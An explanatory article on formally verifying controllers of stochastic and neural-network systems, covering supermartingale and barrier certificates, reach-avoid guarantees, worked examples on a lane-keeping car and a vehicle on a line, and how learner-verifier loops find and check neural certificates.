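# Formal verification and guarantees for controllers of stochastic and learned systems

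## Controllers, random disturbances and the idea of a guarantee

A controller is a rule that turns measurements of a machine's condition into the machine's next action. Autopilots, thermostats and lane-keeping systems all contain one. Formally verifying a controller means proving mathematically that the machine will behave acceptably under it. The field developed in control engineering, where the rules were mostly short formulas. Verification has become harder partly because many of the newest controllers are neural networks, whose behaviour nobody wrote down line by line. It is also harder because real machines are subject to gusts, slippery patches and sensor noise that engineers can describe only through probabilities. A proof about such a machine therefore usually shows only that it will behave acceptably with at least a stated probability. Some AI researchers hope to extend such proofs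 to far more general systems. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) lists verification as both a short-term and a long-term priority.

### The loop

For a car that keeps itself in its lane, the *state* is a few numbers that describe the car at any moment: its distance from the centre of the lane, its heading and its speed. The *action* is the steering angle, and the *disturbance* is the push from wind and ruts. The controller, which machine-learning researchers call a policy, maps each state to an action. The action and disturbance together move the car into a new state, and the controller responds with another action. The controller and car interacting over time form the *closed loop*.

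In symbols:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t)), with u(t) = π(x(t)).

Here t is the time step, x(t) the state, u(t) the action and w(t) the disturbance. The controller is π, and the dynamics f is the function that gives the next state from the current state, action and disturbance. Each w(t) is drawn independently from a fixed probability distribution d. Together, f and d are the *model*. *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2021) uses exactly this equation, as does much of the later literature. Engineers usually fit f to observed data, so the disturbance also has to account for the error in that fit, as Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022) point out in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*.

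In a simplified version of this example, let x(t) be the car's distance in metres to the left of the lane's centre at step t. At each step, the steering halves this distance, and a gust then shifts the car by w(t), which is 0.3 metres to the left or right with equal probability. The closed loop is x(t+1) = 0.5·x(t) + w(t).

### Why engineers train controllers, and what an average hides

The classical way to get π is optimal control, in which an engineer writes down f and chooses a cost, and a computer solves for the actions that minimise it. In reinforcement learning, the controller is instead a neural network that improves by trial and error, usually in a simulator, to collect more of a numerical reward. This has worked better for very agile machines. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) compared one trained controller with two optimal-control methods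 by flying a racing drone through a course of gates. In a simulator with realistic aerodynamics, the trained controller finished every run, while the other two finished 0 and 20 per cent. On the physical drone, the trained controller finished 85 per cent of runs, and the other two finished 0 and 50 per cent.

When Song and colleagues made reinforcement learning minimise the same tracking error as the classical method, it tracked worse. Its advantage came from being able to maximise progress through the gates directly, while optimal control had to convert the race into a reference path and then follow it. *Race to Recovery* (2026) reports the same ordering for car racing and drifting. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, 2026) describes training entirely in simulation as a widely used way to make robots walk.

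Reinforcement learning, though, ordinarily maximises *expected* reward, the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Suppose a cautious driving policy earns 100 points on every trip, while a faster one earns 110 on ninety-eight trips out of a hundred and crashes on the other two, losing 100 points each time. The faster policy averages 105.8, so training favours it. A crash penalty above 390 points would give the cautious policy the higher average, but the designer can calculate that threshold only by already knowing how often the faster policy crashes. García and Fernández (2015) note in their survey of safe reinforcement learning that maximising long-term reward does not necessarily avoid rare, large losses.

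Capping the average cost, a natural repair, only weakly limits the chance of a large cost. *BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) gives the example of a policy that has zero cost in 95 per cent of runs and a large cost L in the rest. Its average cost is 0.05·L, so with a budget of 1, L can be as high as 20. If costs are never negative, Markov's inequality guarantees that any policy within this budget has at most a one in twenty chance of a cost of 20 or more. To lower that bound to one in a million with the same inequality, the designer would have to cap the average at 0.00002 and then show that the trained network respects the cap.

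Other researchers change the objective. *Beyond Expectation* (Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues, 2026) replaces the average reward with an exponential utility. For small values of a parameter β, this is roughly the mean reward plus β/2 times its variance, so a negative β penalises spread. Such objectives can make a policy more cautious, but they do not by themselves quantify the chance of a crash. Hou and colleagues state that their own penalty for uncertain predictions provides no safety guarantee. If the reward is built from a formal specification, the best possible policy may maximise the chance of meeting that specification. But, as Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) observe in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, training may not find that policy, and outside small finite problems there is typically no guarantee that the trained policy succeeds with any given probability.

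### Runs, statistics and proofs

A trained controller can be checked for safety by testing or by simulation. Testing uses the real machine, so the physics is right, but runs are few and expensive, and a crash can destroy a drone. Simulation uses a model, which can be run thousands of times if necessary. Prajna (2005), in *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification*, explains that simulation alone can never prove that a controller is safe, because the state varies continuously and simulation may miss the unsafe behaviours among infinitely many possible ones.

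Statistical estimation attaches a number to a batch of runs. Song and colleagues started each controller from 50 random positions in simulation. If the runs are independent, fifty successes out of fifty support, with 95 per cent confidence, the claim that the success rate exceeds about 94 per cent. That is a respectable claim, but it concerns starting positions drawn the way those fifty were, and it concerns the simulator. The real drone managed 85 per cent. (More refined methods turn samples into guarantees, which themselves hold only with a stated confidence.)

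Unlike simulation, a proof uses f, d and π to establish a conclusion about every state in a region, including states that no one has simulated. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds of evidence. Its software first tests each candidate argument on a finite sample of states and discards those that fail, because this test takes little computation. It accepts a remaining candidate only after a formal proof, because passing the test "provides no guarantee".

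The price is that a proof is about equations. Russell and colleagues write the general form of a verification theorem as "If environment satisfies assumptions φ then behavior satisfies requirements ψ". For a stochastic system with a controller, the statement becomes:

> For this model (f and d), this controller π, and every starting state x(0) in a set X₀, the run satisfies the specification with probability at least p.

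The probability is taken over the disturbances alone, and the bound must hold from every starting state in X₀. A controller that succeeds with probability below p from one corner of X₀ does not qualify, however well it performs elsewhere. In this respect the guarantee is stronger than a success rate averaged over random starts. However, p is only a lower bound. The true probability may be much higher, and a failed proof attempt does not show that the controller is dangerous.

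The *specification* is the formal statement of which runs count as acceptable. Three kinds matter most.

*Safety* requires that the state never enter an unsafe set, such as the positions outside the lane. A parked car satisfies it.

*Stability* requires that the system settle at a chosen point or region and stay there. Lechner and colleagues use a strong version for stochastic systems, in which the distance to the region must shrink to zero with probability 1 from any starting state. They give the example of a car that has left its lane and must return to it. Stability alone does not limit how far the car swerves before it settles.

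*Reach-avoid* closes both loopholes by requiring the car to reach its destination without leaving the lane. Žikelić and colleagues define it as the set of runs in which the state reaches a target set at some step t without having been in the unsafe set at any step up to t. Engineers can write more complex requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order in time. One of Prajna's examples requires one vehicle to reach its zone before another enters a different zone.

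### An energy that always falls

For systems without random disturbances, the standard proof of stability is well over a century old and does not require computing any trajectories. A pendulum with friction, for example, loses energy for as long as it moves, so it must end up hanging still. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov generalised this idea. A *Lyapunov function* V assigns a number to every state. V is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else, and it decreases along every trajectory of the closed loop. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) describes two consequences. A system that starts in a set of the form "all states with V at most c" stays there, because it could leave only if V rose. And because V keeps falling but cannot go below zero, the system approaches the goal.

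In the car example without gusts, V(x) = x² works. Each step halves x and so divides V by four. The whole proof is the inequality x²/4 < x² for every nonzero x, which covers infinitely many trajectories.

Wind can make V rise. A car 0.4 metres to the left steers back to 0.2 metres, and a gust then puts it either 0.5 metres to the left or 0.1 metres to the right. V goes from 0.16 to either 0.25 or 0.01, so it rises half the time. Choosing a different V does not solve the problem, because V is zero when the car is exactly at the centre and must rise when the next gust pushes the car away. Žikelić and colleagues accordingly note that one cannot in general impose a guaranteed decrease on a stochastic system.

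One could instead plan for the worst gust, which works in this example. A car that starts within 0.6 metres of the centre never gets further out, since half of 0.6 is 0.3 and the largest gust adds another 0.3. But if the gusts follow a bell curve, a push of any size is possible, so no controller passes a worst-case analysis. Prajna calls worst-case answers for stochastic systems very conservative and argues that it is more natural to bound the probability of reaching the unsafe set.

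A weaker form of Lyapunov's condition still holds. The average of 0.25 and 0.01 is 0.13, which is less than 0.16, so V falls *in expectation* whenever the car is more than about 0.35 metres off centre. Most proofs about stochastic controllers now rely on functions with this weaker property, known as supermartingale certificates.

### From Lyapunov to neural certificates

Lyapunov published his theory in 1892, and Harold Kushner extended it to stochastic systems in the 1960s. For most of that history, people had to find V by hand, which Dawson and colleagues describe as a matter of intuition and luck. Computers later began to automate the search for systems with polynomial dynamics. A polynomial that is a sum of squares cannot be negative, and software can look for such sums efficiently, so engineers could use it to search for a V guaranteed to have the required signs.

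Prajna's thesis, and then *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas, 2007), extended the method from stability to safety. A *barrier certificate* is a function of the state whose zero level separates the unsafe set from every trajectory that begins in the starting set. In one of the systems that Cao and colleagues treat, the state is a point in the plane that starts within 0.6 of the origin, and the unsafe set is a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). The certificate 1 − x₁² − x₂² is zero on the circle of radius 1 around the origin. To prove safety, it is enough to check that the starting set lies inside this circle, that the unsafe disc lies outside it, and that the controlled motion points inward everywhere on it. For stochastic systems, the 2007 method gives an upper bound on the probability of reaching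 the unsafe set, and Prajna's thesis presents it as the first computational method to give a verifiable bound of that kind.

Sum-of-squares methods work only for polynomial systems and scale badly, so researchers began using neural networks for the certificate as well as the controller. Training usually penalises the network wherever it violates the required inequalities on a large random sample of states. Dawson and colleagues warn that a penalty of zero is only statistical evidence, so a separate program, the verifier, has to check the states in between. Lechner and colleagues applied this combination of training and verification to stability under random disturbance in 2021. Žikelić and colleagues followed with reach-avoid guarantees for a chosen probability p and no time limit. In the newest variant, from October 2026, Cao and colleagues have a language model propose certificates for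 systems without randomness, which automated solvers or the proof assistant Lean then check. Certificates for 81 of 105 benchmark problems passed.

System size is still the obstacle to formal guarantees. For stochastic systems in continuous time, *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) puts the practical limit of its fully proved neural certificates at around five state variables. A sampling-based variant can handle more, but its guarantee holds only with a stated confidence. A drone modelled as a single rigid body needs twelve state variables: three for position, three for orientation, and a rate of change for each. Frey and colleagues report that legged robots can do substantially more in practice than anyone can formally guarantee.

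## What a probabilistic safety certificate proves

Žikelić and colleagues devised the *reach-avoid supermartingale* as a certificate for reach-avoid specifications. A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value is never above its present value, like the money of a gambler whose every bet favours the casino. If a function V of the state behaves this way along every run, starts low, and must reach a high value before the machine can enter the unsafe set, it follows by a short argument that the probability of failure is limited.

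### The four conditions

Fix a starting set, a target set, an unsafe set that does not overlap the target, and a probability p below 1. Write λ for 1/(1−p), so that p = 0.99 gives λ = 100. A continuous function V is a reach-avoid supermartingale if it meets four conditions:

1. *Nonnegativity.* V(x) ≥ 0 at every state.
2. *Start.* V(x) ≤ 1 at every starting state.
3. *Safety.* V(x) ≥ λ at every unsafe state.
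4. *Expected decrease.* There is a single number ε > 0 such that, at every state outside the target where V(x) ≤ λ, the expected value of V after the next step is at most V(x) − ε.

The fourth condition is E[V(f(x, π(x), w))] ≤ V(x) − ε, where the average is over disturbances w drawn from d. Only this condition involves the controller, the dynamics and the disturbance. The other three constrain the values of V on sets that an engineer has specified in the state space, so a mistake about the machine's physics can invalidate the certificate only through the fourth condition.

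The proof treats the run as over once it reaches the target or V reaches or exceeds λ, so there is no restriction on how V changes after that. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) requires the decrease only where V is strictly below λ, which is enough for the proof. The method cannot certify p = 1 when there are unsafe states, because λ would be infinite.

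### The proof

For a run that starts at a fixed state x(0), let X(t) equal V(x(t)) until the run reaches either the target or a state with V ≥ λ. From that time on, X(t) stays at 0 if the run reached the target first, and at λ if it reached a state with V ≥ λ first.

This record is a supermartingale. It stays constant once the run is over. Before then, condition 4 makes the expected next value of V at most V(x(t)) − ε, and the recording rule never raises this expectation, because it only replaces values that are at least 0 with 0, or values that are at least λ with λ.

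The run must also end. Each step before the end lowers the record's expected value by at least ε. The record starts at V(x(0)) and cannot go below zero, so the expected number of steps is at most V(x(0))/ε. (The paper's appendix mistakenly omits the division by ε, but the argument needs only a finite bound.) A random time with a finite average is finite with probability 1, so the record ends at 0 or at λ with probability 1.

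What remains is the chance of ending at λ. For any nonnegative supermartingale,

P(sup X(t) ≥ λ) ≤ E[X(0)]/λ,

where sup X(t) is the highest level that X ever reaches. A gambler who starts with £1, plays only unfavourable games and cannot go into debt has at most a one in a hundred chance of ever holding £100. To see why, let the gambler stop on first holding at least λ, or after n rounds if that has not happened. No stopping rule of this kind can push the expected final sum above the initial one. The gambler ends with at least λ in the cases where the sum got that high, and with at least 0 in all the others. So λ times the probability of reaching λ within n rounds is at most E[X(0)]. This holds for every n, and hence without any time limit.

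This is Ville's inequality. Markov's inequality gives the same bound for the value of X at one chosen step, but Ville's covers all steps together, so a condition about a single step can yield a guarantee for an unlimited run.

Here E[X(0)] is V(x(0)), which is at most 1 by condition 2. The record therefore reaches λ with probability at most 1/λ = 1 − p. In all other runs, except for a set of probability zero, it ends at 0. In those runs the machine reaches its target while V stays below λ, so by condition 3 it meets no unsafe state on the way. The machine therefore reaches its target safely with probability at least p.

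### A vehicle on a line

A vehicle sits on a line of numbered positions. At each step, the controller moves it one place towards 0 with probability 0.8, and a disturbance pushes it one place away with probability 0.2. The vehicle starts at 3, its target is 0, and position 7 is unsafe.

Try V(x) = 3^(x−3), which triples with each place away from the target:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
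|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 1/27 | 1/9 | 1/3 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 81 |

V is never negative, it is 1 at the start, and it is 81 at the unsafe point. Setting λ = 81 gives p = 80/81, or about 98.8 per cent. For condition 4, a step towards 0 divides V by three and a step away multiplies it by three, so the expected next value is

0.8 · V(x)/3 + 0.2 · 3V(x) = (13/15) · V(x), or about 0.867 · V(x).

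V falls by 2/15 of its value on average. The smallest average fall is 2/135, at position 1, so ε = 2/135 works for every position from 1 to 6. All four conditions hold, and the vehicle reaches 0 before 7 with probability at least 80/81.

This example is simple enough to solve exactly. Let h(x) be the probability of hitting 7 before 0 from position x. Then h(0) = 0, h(7) = 1, and in between h(x) = 0.8·h(x−1) + 0.2·h(x+1). The solution is h(x) = (4^x − 1)/(4^7 − 1). From position 3, the probability of failure is 63/16,383, or about 0.38 per cent, so the true probability of success is about 99.6 per cent. The certificate's upper bound on the failure probability is roughly three times the true value.

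### Why the bound is cautious

The whole gap between the certified maximum of 1.2 per cent and the actual 0.38 per cent can be explained by where the expected value of V goes. V starts at 1 and equals 81 at the unsafe point, so if all the expected value ended up there, the probability of reaching that point would be 1/81, which is the certified maximum. Only 0.31 of the expected value ends up there (0.38 per cent of runs, each with V = 81). Another 0.04 remains at the target, where V is 1/27 but is treated as zero in the proof. The other 0.65 is lost through expected decreases during the run, which are left out of the inequality.

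In *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023) use part of that decrease to tighten the limit on the failure probability. They express the decrease as a factor γ below 1, so that the expected next value of V is at most γ·V(x), and show that this form is equivalent to the original one. If the machine cannot reach the unsafe set in fewer than N steps, V must have been shrinking on average for at least N steps before any failure, and the limit drops from 1/λ to γ^N/λ. On the line, γ is 13/15 and the vehicle needs at least four steps to get from 3 to 7, so the limit falls from 1.2 to 0.7 per cent. Their general formula for N is coarser because it uses only the largest possible rise of V in one step. Here that rise is 54, between positions 6 and 7, so the formula gives only N = 1. The gain can be large for certificates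 that rise more gently. In one of their calculations, with γ = 0.99, a certificate with λ = 100 guarantees a safety probability of at least 99.87 per cent instead of 99.

A better V also raises the certified probability. Any base between 1 and 4 satisfies condition 4 in this example, and a base of 3.9 certifies 99.57 per cent. This was easy to find only because the vehicle has eight positions and one rule. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that computing the exact probability is generally intractable, so researchers settle for lower bounds.

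### A wrong number in the model

Suppose the disturbance is stronger than the engineer believed, and the vehicle moves away from 0 with probability 0.3. The exact formula, with 7/3 in place of 4, gives a failure rate of 3.1 per cent, which exceeds the certificate's upper bound of 1.2 per cent.

The theorem is still true, but it no longer applies because condition 4 fails. Conditions 1 to 3 still hold, since they do not involve the disturbance. The expected next value of V is now 0.7/3 + 0.3·3, or about 1.13, times the present value at every position between the target and the unsafe point.

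For a general probability q of a step away, the factor is (1 − q)/3 + 3q, which is below 1 when q is below 0.25. At exactly 0.25, the expected value of V stays constant. The bound still holds because Ville's inequality applies and a vehicle on a short line like this one always ends up at one end or the other. The true failure rate is 1.19 per cent, compared with the certified 1.23 per cent. The claim becomes false at about q = 0.252.

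An engineer who doubts the figure of 0.2 can choose a flatter V, which certifies less but tolerates more error:

| Certificate | Certified success | Holds while the chance of a step away is below |
|---|---|---|
| V(x) = 3.9^(x−3) | 99.6% | 0.204 |
| V(x) = 3^(x−3) | 98.8% | 0.25 |
| V(x) = 2^(x−3) | 93.8% | 0.333 |
| V(x) = x/3 | 57.1% | 0.5 |

The certificate with the highest probability allows almost no error in the model. A reader who sees only "99.6 per cent" cannot tell how wrong the disturbance model can be before the guarantee no longer holds.

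### What the theorem covers

*Horizon.* The guarantee has no time limit, which makes it stronger than one covering only the next thousand steps, but it also sets no deadline for arrival. The vehicle on the line is almost certain to arrive eventually, but the probability that it arrives within five steps is only 76 per cent, and within ten steps 93 per cent. The proof also gives an upper bound on the average arrival time, V(x(0))/ε, but this bound can be very loose. In the example it is 67.5 steps, while the true average is about 5. The theorem does not cover what happens after arrival, so a car that reaches its parking bay at speed and crashes through the far wall still meets the specification.

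The probability also applies only to a single run. If a vehicle makes a hundred independent trips, each certified at 80/81, the certificates guarantee only a 29 per cent chance that all the trips succeed. Chaining tasks multiplies the bounds in the same way. Žikelić and colleagues tested their 2023 method on a nine-room floor plan, where they certified one leg at 75.1 per cent and the next at 71.4 per cent, so the bound for completing both is 53.6 per cent.

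Controllers can be chained only because the bound holds from every starting state, since the first controller may deliver the vehicle anywhere in the second's starting region. The theorem doesn't cover states outside that region, but the same proof shows that the controller succeeds with probability at least 1 − V(x(0))/λ from any state x(0) where V is below λ. *Reach-Avoid Certificates for Contact-based Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2026) states this pointwise version for machines whose controller acts at moments of contact. On the line, the bound is 99.6 per cent from position 2 and 66.7 per cent from position 6, where the true probability of success is 75 per cent.

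The theorem limits the probability of reaching the unsafe set, regardless of how severe the outcome is. If the set contains both "a wheel touches the lane marking" and "the car hits a pedestrian", the theorem limits the probability that either happens, and the permitted 1.2 per cent could consist entirely of pedestrian collisions. A higher value of V at an unsafe state does not indicate greater harm, because condition 3 only requires V to be at least λ there. To set a stricter limit on the grave outcomes, an engineer has to define a smaller unsafe set for them and certify it separately, with a higher p.

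The theorem accounts for a failed motor or a child on the track only if the model includes such events. The model also makes a subtler assumption, that disturbances are independent from step to step. Suppose that the vehicle moves away from 0 with probability 1/6 on nine days out of ten, and with probability 1/2 on the tenth, which is windy. The average over days is exactly the 0.2 in the model, but the windy day brings many bad steps in a row, and the overall failure rate is about 4.4 per cent, more than three times the certified maximum.

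### Other certificates

The reach-avoid supermartingale combines two older tools. If the target set is empty and ε is 0, it becomes the stepwise form of the stochastic barrier certificate of Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas. The only requirement on how V changes is then that it not increase on average, and Ville's inequality still limits the probability of ever entering the unsafe set to 1/λ. The certificate no longer proves progress, because V can stay constant.

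A *ranking supermartingale* proves that the system reaches its target, but not that it avoids unsafe states on the way. Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan introduced it in 2013 to prove that computer programs with random choices eventually stop, and Lechner and colleagues applied it to control. V must be nonnegative and fall by ε on average everywhere outside the target, with no levels set for starting or unsafe states. These conditions prove arrival with probability 1 and bound the average time it takes. If no disturbance can push the system out of the target again, they also prove stability. On the line, V(x) = x falls by 0.6 per step on average, so from position 3 the vehicle needs at most five steps on average. But if the line continues beyond 7 under the same rule, the guarantee also covers runs that pass through the unsafe point before reaching the target.

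One can still get a safety bound from a ranking supermartingale by rescaling it to be at most 1 at the start and using its lowest value on the unsafe set. For V(x) = x this gives the 57.1 per cent in the table above, far below the 98.8 per cent from the function built to account for the unsafe point. Žikelić and colleagues ran the same comparison with neural networks. For balancing a pendulum upright under random disturbance, the rescaled ranking function certified a probability of 47.9 per cent and the reach-avoid supermartingale 92.1 per cent. For a simple two-dimensional system the figures were 83.4 and 93.3 per cent. In a collision-avoidance task the rescaled function certified nothing, while the reach-avoid supermartingale certified 90.4 per cent.

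Another option is to use both older tools together, one function for safety and another for arrival. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the usual way of doing this is too strict, because the safety function must keep the system safe forever, even after it reaches the target. If the disturbance is normally distributed and the safe set is bounded, a disturbance will eventually push the system out of that set, so the method certifies nothing, even for a system that nearly always reaches its target first. The reach-avoid supermartingale avoids this problem by ending the run at the target. However, it requires that no disturbance carry the state out of the region where V is defined, since otherwise the expected next value of V is undefined. Treating everything outside that region as unsafe and setting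 V to at least λ there solves this.

For tasks with a deadline, *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2026) uses a separate function for each number of remaining steps. This tightens the bounds, but for H steps the worst-case computation grows by a factor of (H+1)³. For tasks with no time limit, the paper uses a single function R. Unlike V, R must be low on unsafe states and must not decrease on average. As printed, the conditions on R omit the strict progress required by condition 4, so they can certify a vehicle that never moves. If R is 1 at every safe position and 0 at the unsafe one, a parked vehicle meets every stated condition, and the formula gives it a success probability of 1.

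Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas stated their stochastic barrier certificate for systems that move continuously. The other certificates described so far are for systems that move in steps, and they do not carry over directly to continuous motion. A certificate that covers the state at each tenth of a second does not rule out the system briefly entering the unsafe set between those times. The stepwise model's dynamics may also be wrong. In *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2025) give a stepwise and a continuous equation that look like versions of the same system. After one unit of time, an average of half the initial displacement remains under the stepwise equation, compared with 61 per cent under the continuous one.

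Neustroev and colleagues replace the expected next value with the *generator*, the average rate at which the certificate V changes at a given state. For a one-dimensional system with drift f and noise intensity g, the generator is f·V′ + ½g²·V″. The first term is the ordinary rate of change along the motion. The second arises because random jitter raises the average of any function that curves upwards, as useful certificates tend to do near unsafe states. If the generator is below a negative constant outside the target, and V is at most α at the start and at least β on unsafe states, the reach-avoid probability is at least 1 − α/β. A second pair of levels inside the target limits the chance that the system leaves again. The bounds on failure add, so guarantees of 90 per cent for arriving safely and 90 per cent for staying give a guarantee of only 80 per cent for both.

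| Certificate | Average change in V | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic barrier | Does not rise | The system avoids the unsafe set for ever, with probability at least 1 − 1/λ | Whether it gets anywhere |
| Ranking supermartingale | Falls by ε outside the target | The system reaches the target with probability 1, within a limited average time | What it passes through on the way |
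| Reach-avoid supermartingale | Falls by ε outside the target while V is below λ | The system reaches the target before the unsafe set, with probability at least 1 − 1/λ | What happens after arrival |
| Reach-avoid-stay, continuous time | Falls at a minimum rate, also in part of the target | The system arrives safely, and stays, each with its own probability | A deadline for arrival |

A failed search for a certificate doesn't show whether the controller or the search was at fault. *Sufficient and Necessary Continuous Barrier-like Conditions for Discrete-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (Xue, 2026) narrows this ambiguity for a related kind of certificate. If the true probability exceeds p by some margin at every starting state, a certificate for p must exist, but it may have sudden jumps, which are hard to represent in software. A continuous certificate and a polynomial one both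 exist if, in addition, the state stays within a bounded region until the run ends and the disturbance spreads the next state out enough that it never has a substantial probability of landing in a tiny region.

The margin also matters on the line. As b approaches 4, the probabilities certified by the functions (b^x − 1)/(b³ − 1) approach the exact 99.6155 per cent, but none reaches it, because reaching it would require b = 4, where the expected decrease is zero.

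## How certificates for neural controllers are found and checked

The vehicle on the line had eight positions and one rule, so a little algebra was enough to find its certificate. A neural controller has thousands of parameters and acts on states that vary continuously, so nobody can write down a V for it by hand. Žikelić and colleagues therefore made V a second neural network and split the work between two programs. A *learner* trains the controller together with a candidate certificate, and a *verifier* tries to prove that the candidate meets the four conditions. When the proof fails at some states, the learner adds those states to its training data.

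### The learner and the verifier

A standard reinforcement learning algorithm first trains the controller, with a reward of +1 for being in the target set and −1 for being in the unsafe set. The learner then trains V on a finite set of states by minimizing a loss function that adds up the violations: how far V exceeds 1 at starting states, how far it falls short of λ at unsafe states, and how far it misses the required decrease elsewhere. To estimate the decrease, the learner draws random disturbances and averages V over the resulting next states. V doesn't have to be trained to be nonnegative, because the last layer of the network can output only positive numbers.

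A low loss is only statistical evidence, so the verifier checks the whole state space without relying on sampling. If it finds a state where a condition fails, the learner adds that state to the training set and trains again. Because the loss depends on where the controller sends the machine, training can remove a violation by changing V, the controller, or both. An engineer who has to keep an existing controller can freeze it and train only V.

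The loop stops when the verifier has proved every condition, and the program then reports a guarantee with probability p. If time runs out first, it reports "Unknown".

### From grid points to every state

The verifier can evaluate the networks at only finitely many states, so it uses *Lipschitz constants* to cover the states in between. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving its input by some distance never moves its output by more than L times that distance. L_f, L_π and L_V denote the constants of the dynamics, the controller and the certificate.

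Now lay a grid over the state space so that every state x is within a distance τ of some grid point g. At the grid points that matter for condition 4, the verifier checks a stricter inequality:

E[V(next state from g)] < V(g) − τ·K, where K = L_V·(L_f·(L_π + 1) + 1).

The margin τ·K allows for the differences between g and x. The controller's actions at the two states differ by at most L_π·τ, so state and action together differ by at most (L_π + 1)·τ. For any one disturbance, the next states then differ by at most L_f·(L_π + 1)·τ, and the values of V at those states differ by at most L_V·L_f·(L_π + 1)·τ. V(x) may also be up to L_V·τ lower than V(g). These two bounds on V add up to τ·K, so if the inequality holds at g, V also falls on average after a step from x. The grid is finite, so the inequality has a smallest slack across the grid points, and that slack can serve as ε.

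In the lane-keeping example, the controller steers by u = −0.5·x. The car's next position is x + u + w, where the gust w is 0.3 or −0.3, so L_f = 1 and L_π = 0.5. The target is the strip within 0.5 metres of the centre. If V is the distance from the centre, then L_V = 1 and K = 2.5. V falls by 0.2 on average at the edge of the target and by more further out. With τ = 0.05 the margin is 0.125, and checking 32 grid points ten centimetres apart proves the decrease for every position between 0.5 and 2 metres on either side. With τ = 0.1 the margin is 0.25, which is more than 0.2, so the check fails at the edge of the target even though V still satisfies the condition.

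That failure is partly due to a crude estimate. The formula adds the effect of steering to the car's displacement (1 + 0.5), but the steering counteracts the displacement (1 − 0.5). With the true figure, K would be 1.5 and the coarser grid would pass. Verifiers for neural networks also lose precision. Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is intractable, so they multiply bounds for the separate layers, and the product is often too high.

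The left-hand side of the inequality is an average over all disturbances, which generally has no formula when V is a neural network. The verifier bounds it from above with *interval arithmetic*. It cuts the range of disturbances into pieces and finds an upper limit on V for each piece by passing intervals, instead of single numbers, through the layers of the network. It then adds up the limits, each weighted by the probability of its piece. If the gust were spread evenly between −0.3 and 0.3, a car one metre from the centre would have a true average V of 0.5 after the next step. Six pieces give a bound of 0.55, and sixty give 0.505. Because the bound is never too low, it cannot make an invalid certificate pass, although it can make a valid one fail.

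Verifiers also use intervals to check the start and safety conditions, one grid cell at a time. *VeRecycle* (2025), a method for salvaging guarantees after a system changes, still combines Lipschitz constants with interval bounds in this way.

### What the grid costs

With 100 points along each axis, the size of the grid depends on the number of state variables as follows:

| State variables | Grid points | Time at a million points per second |
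|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 0.01 seconds |
| 4 | 100 million | 100 seconds |
| 6 | 1 trillion | 12 days |
| 12 (a rigid drone) | 10²⁴ | 32 billion years |

These figures are underestimates, because Žikelić and colleagues measure distance by summing the differences along all axes, so keeping the same τ requires a finer spacing as the number of axes grows. Matching the τ of a two-dimensional grid with 100 points per axis takes 200 points per axis in four dimensions, or 1.6 billion points in total, and 300 per axis in six dimensions, or 729 trillion in total.

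Breaking up a long task, as Žikelić and colleagues did for their nine-room floor plan, makes each certificate easier to find but leaves the number of state variables unchanged. The main alternative to certificates is *abstraction*, which also divides up the state space. Software replaces the continuous system with a finite set of cells and bounds the probability of moving from each cell to every other. In *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization*, Riccardi, Badings and colleagues (2026) use abstraction to compute a set of controllers that all meet the specification with the required probability. A second program can choose among them while the machine runs, for example to save energy. Their running example is a car with three state variables.

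### The first results

In 2023, Žikelić and colleagues published tests of their loop on three tasks, each with two state variables. The controller and the certificate each had two hidden layers of 128 units, and each run had a limit of three hours. Of the values of p they tried, the highest the program could prove were 93.3 per cent for the linear system, 92.1 per cent for the pendulum and 90.4 per cent for obstacle avoidance. A permitted failure rate of 7 to 10 per cent is far too high for a machine that carries people, but at the time no other method gave reach-avoid guarantees over an unlimited time horizon for stochastic systems this general.

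In a second experiment, they began with poorly trained controllers, which had received 20 rounds of reinforcement learning instead of 100. With the controller frozen, the search for a certificate failed on all three tasks. When the learner could also change the controller, the program certified 96.7 per cent for the linear system and 80.9 per cent for the obstacle task, but it failed again on the pendulum. Žikelić and colleagues conclude that the loop needs a decent controller to start from. The 96.7 per cent is higher than the 93.3 per cent certified on the same system after full training, so these percentages evidently depend on how the search happened to go as well as on how safe the controllers were.

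### Reaching higher probabilities

A higher p requires a steeper certificate. V must rise from at most 1 in the starting set to at least λ in the unsafe set, and λ is 100 for p = 0.99 but a million for p = 0.999999. If the two sets are one unit apart, L_V must be at least 99 in the first case and 999,999 in the second. K grows in proportion, so to keep the same margin, the verifier would need a grid about 10,000 times finer along each axis, or 100 million times as many points in two dimensions.

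Badings and colleagues avoid most of this by training a network U to represent the logarithm of V. U must be at most 0 in the starting set and at least log λ in the unsafe set. For p = 0.999999, log λ is only 13.8. The decrease condition becomes log E[exp(U(next state))] ≤ U(x) − ε. This is stricter than requiring U to decrease on average, because the exponential gives extra weight to rare high values, but in their experiments the lower threshold helped more than the stricter condition hurt.

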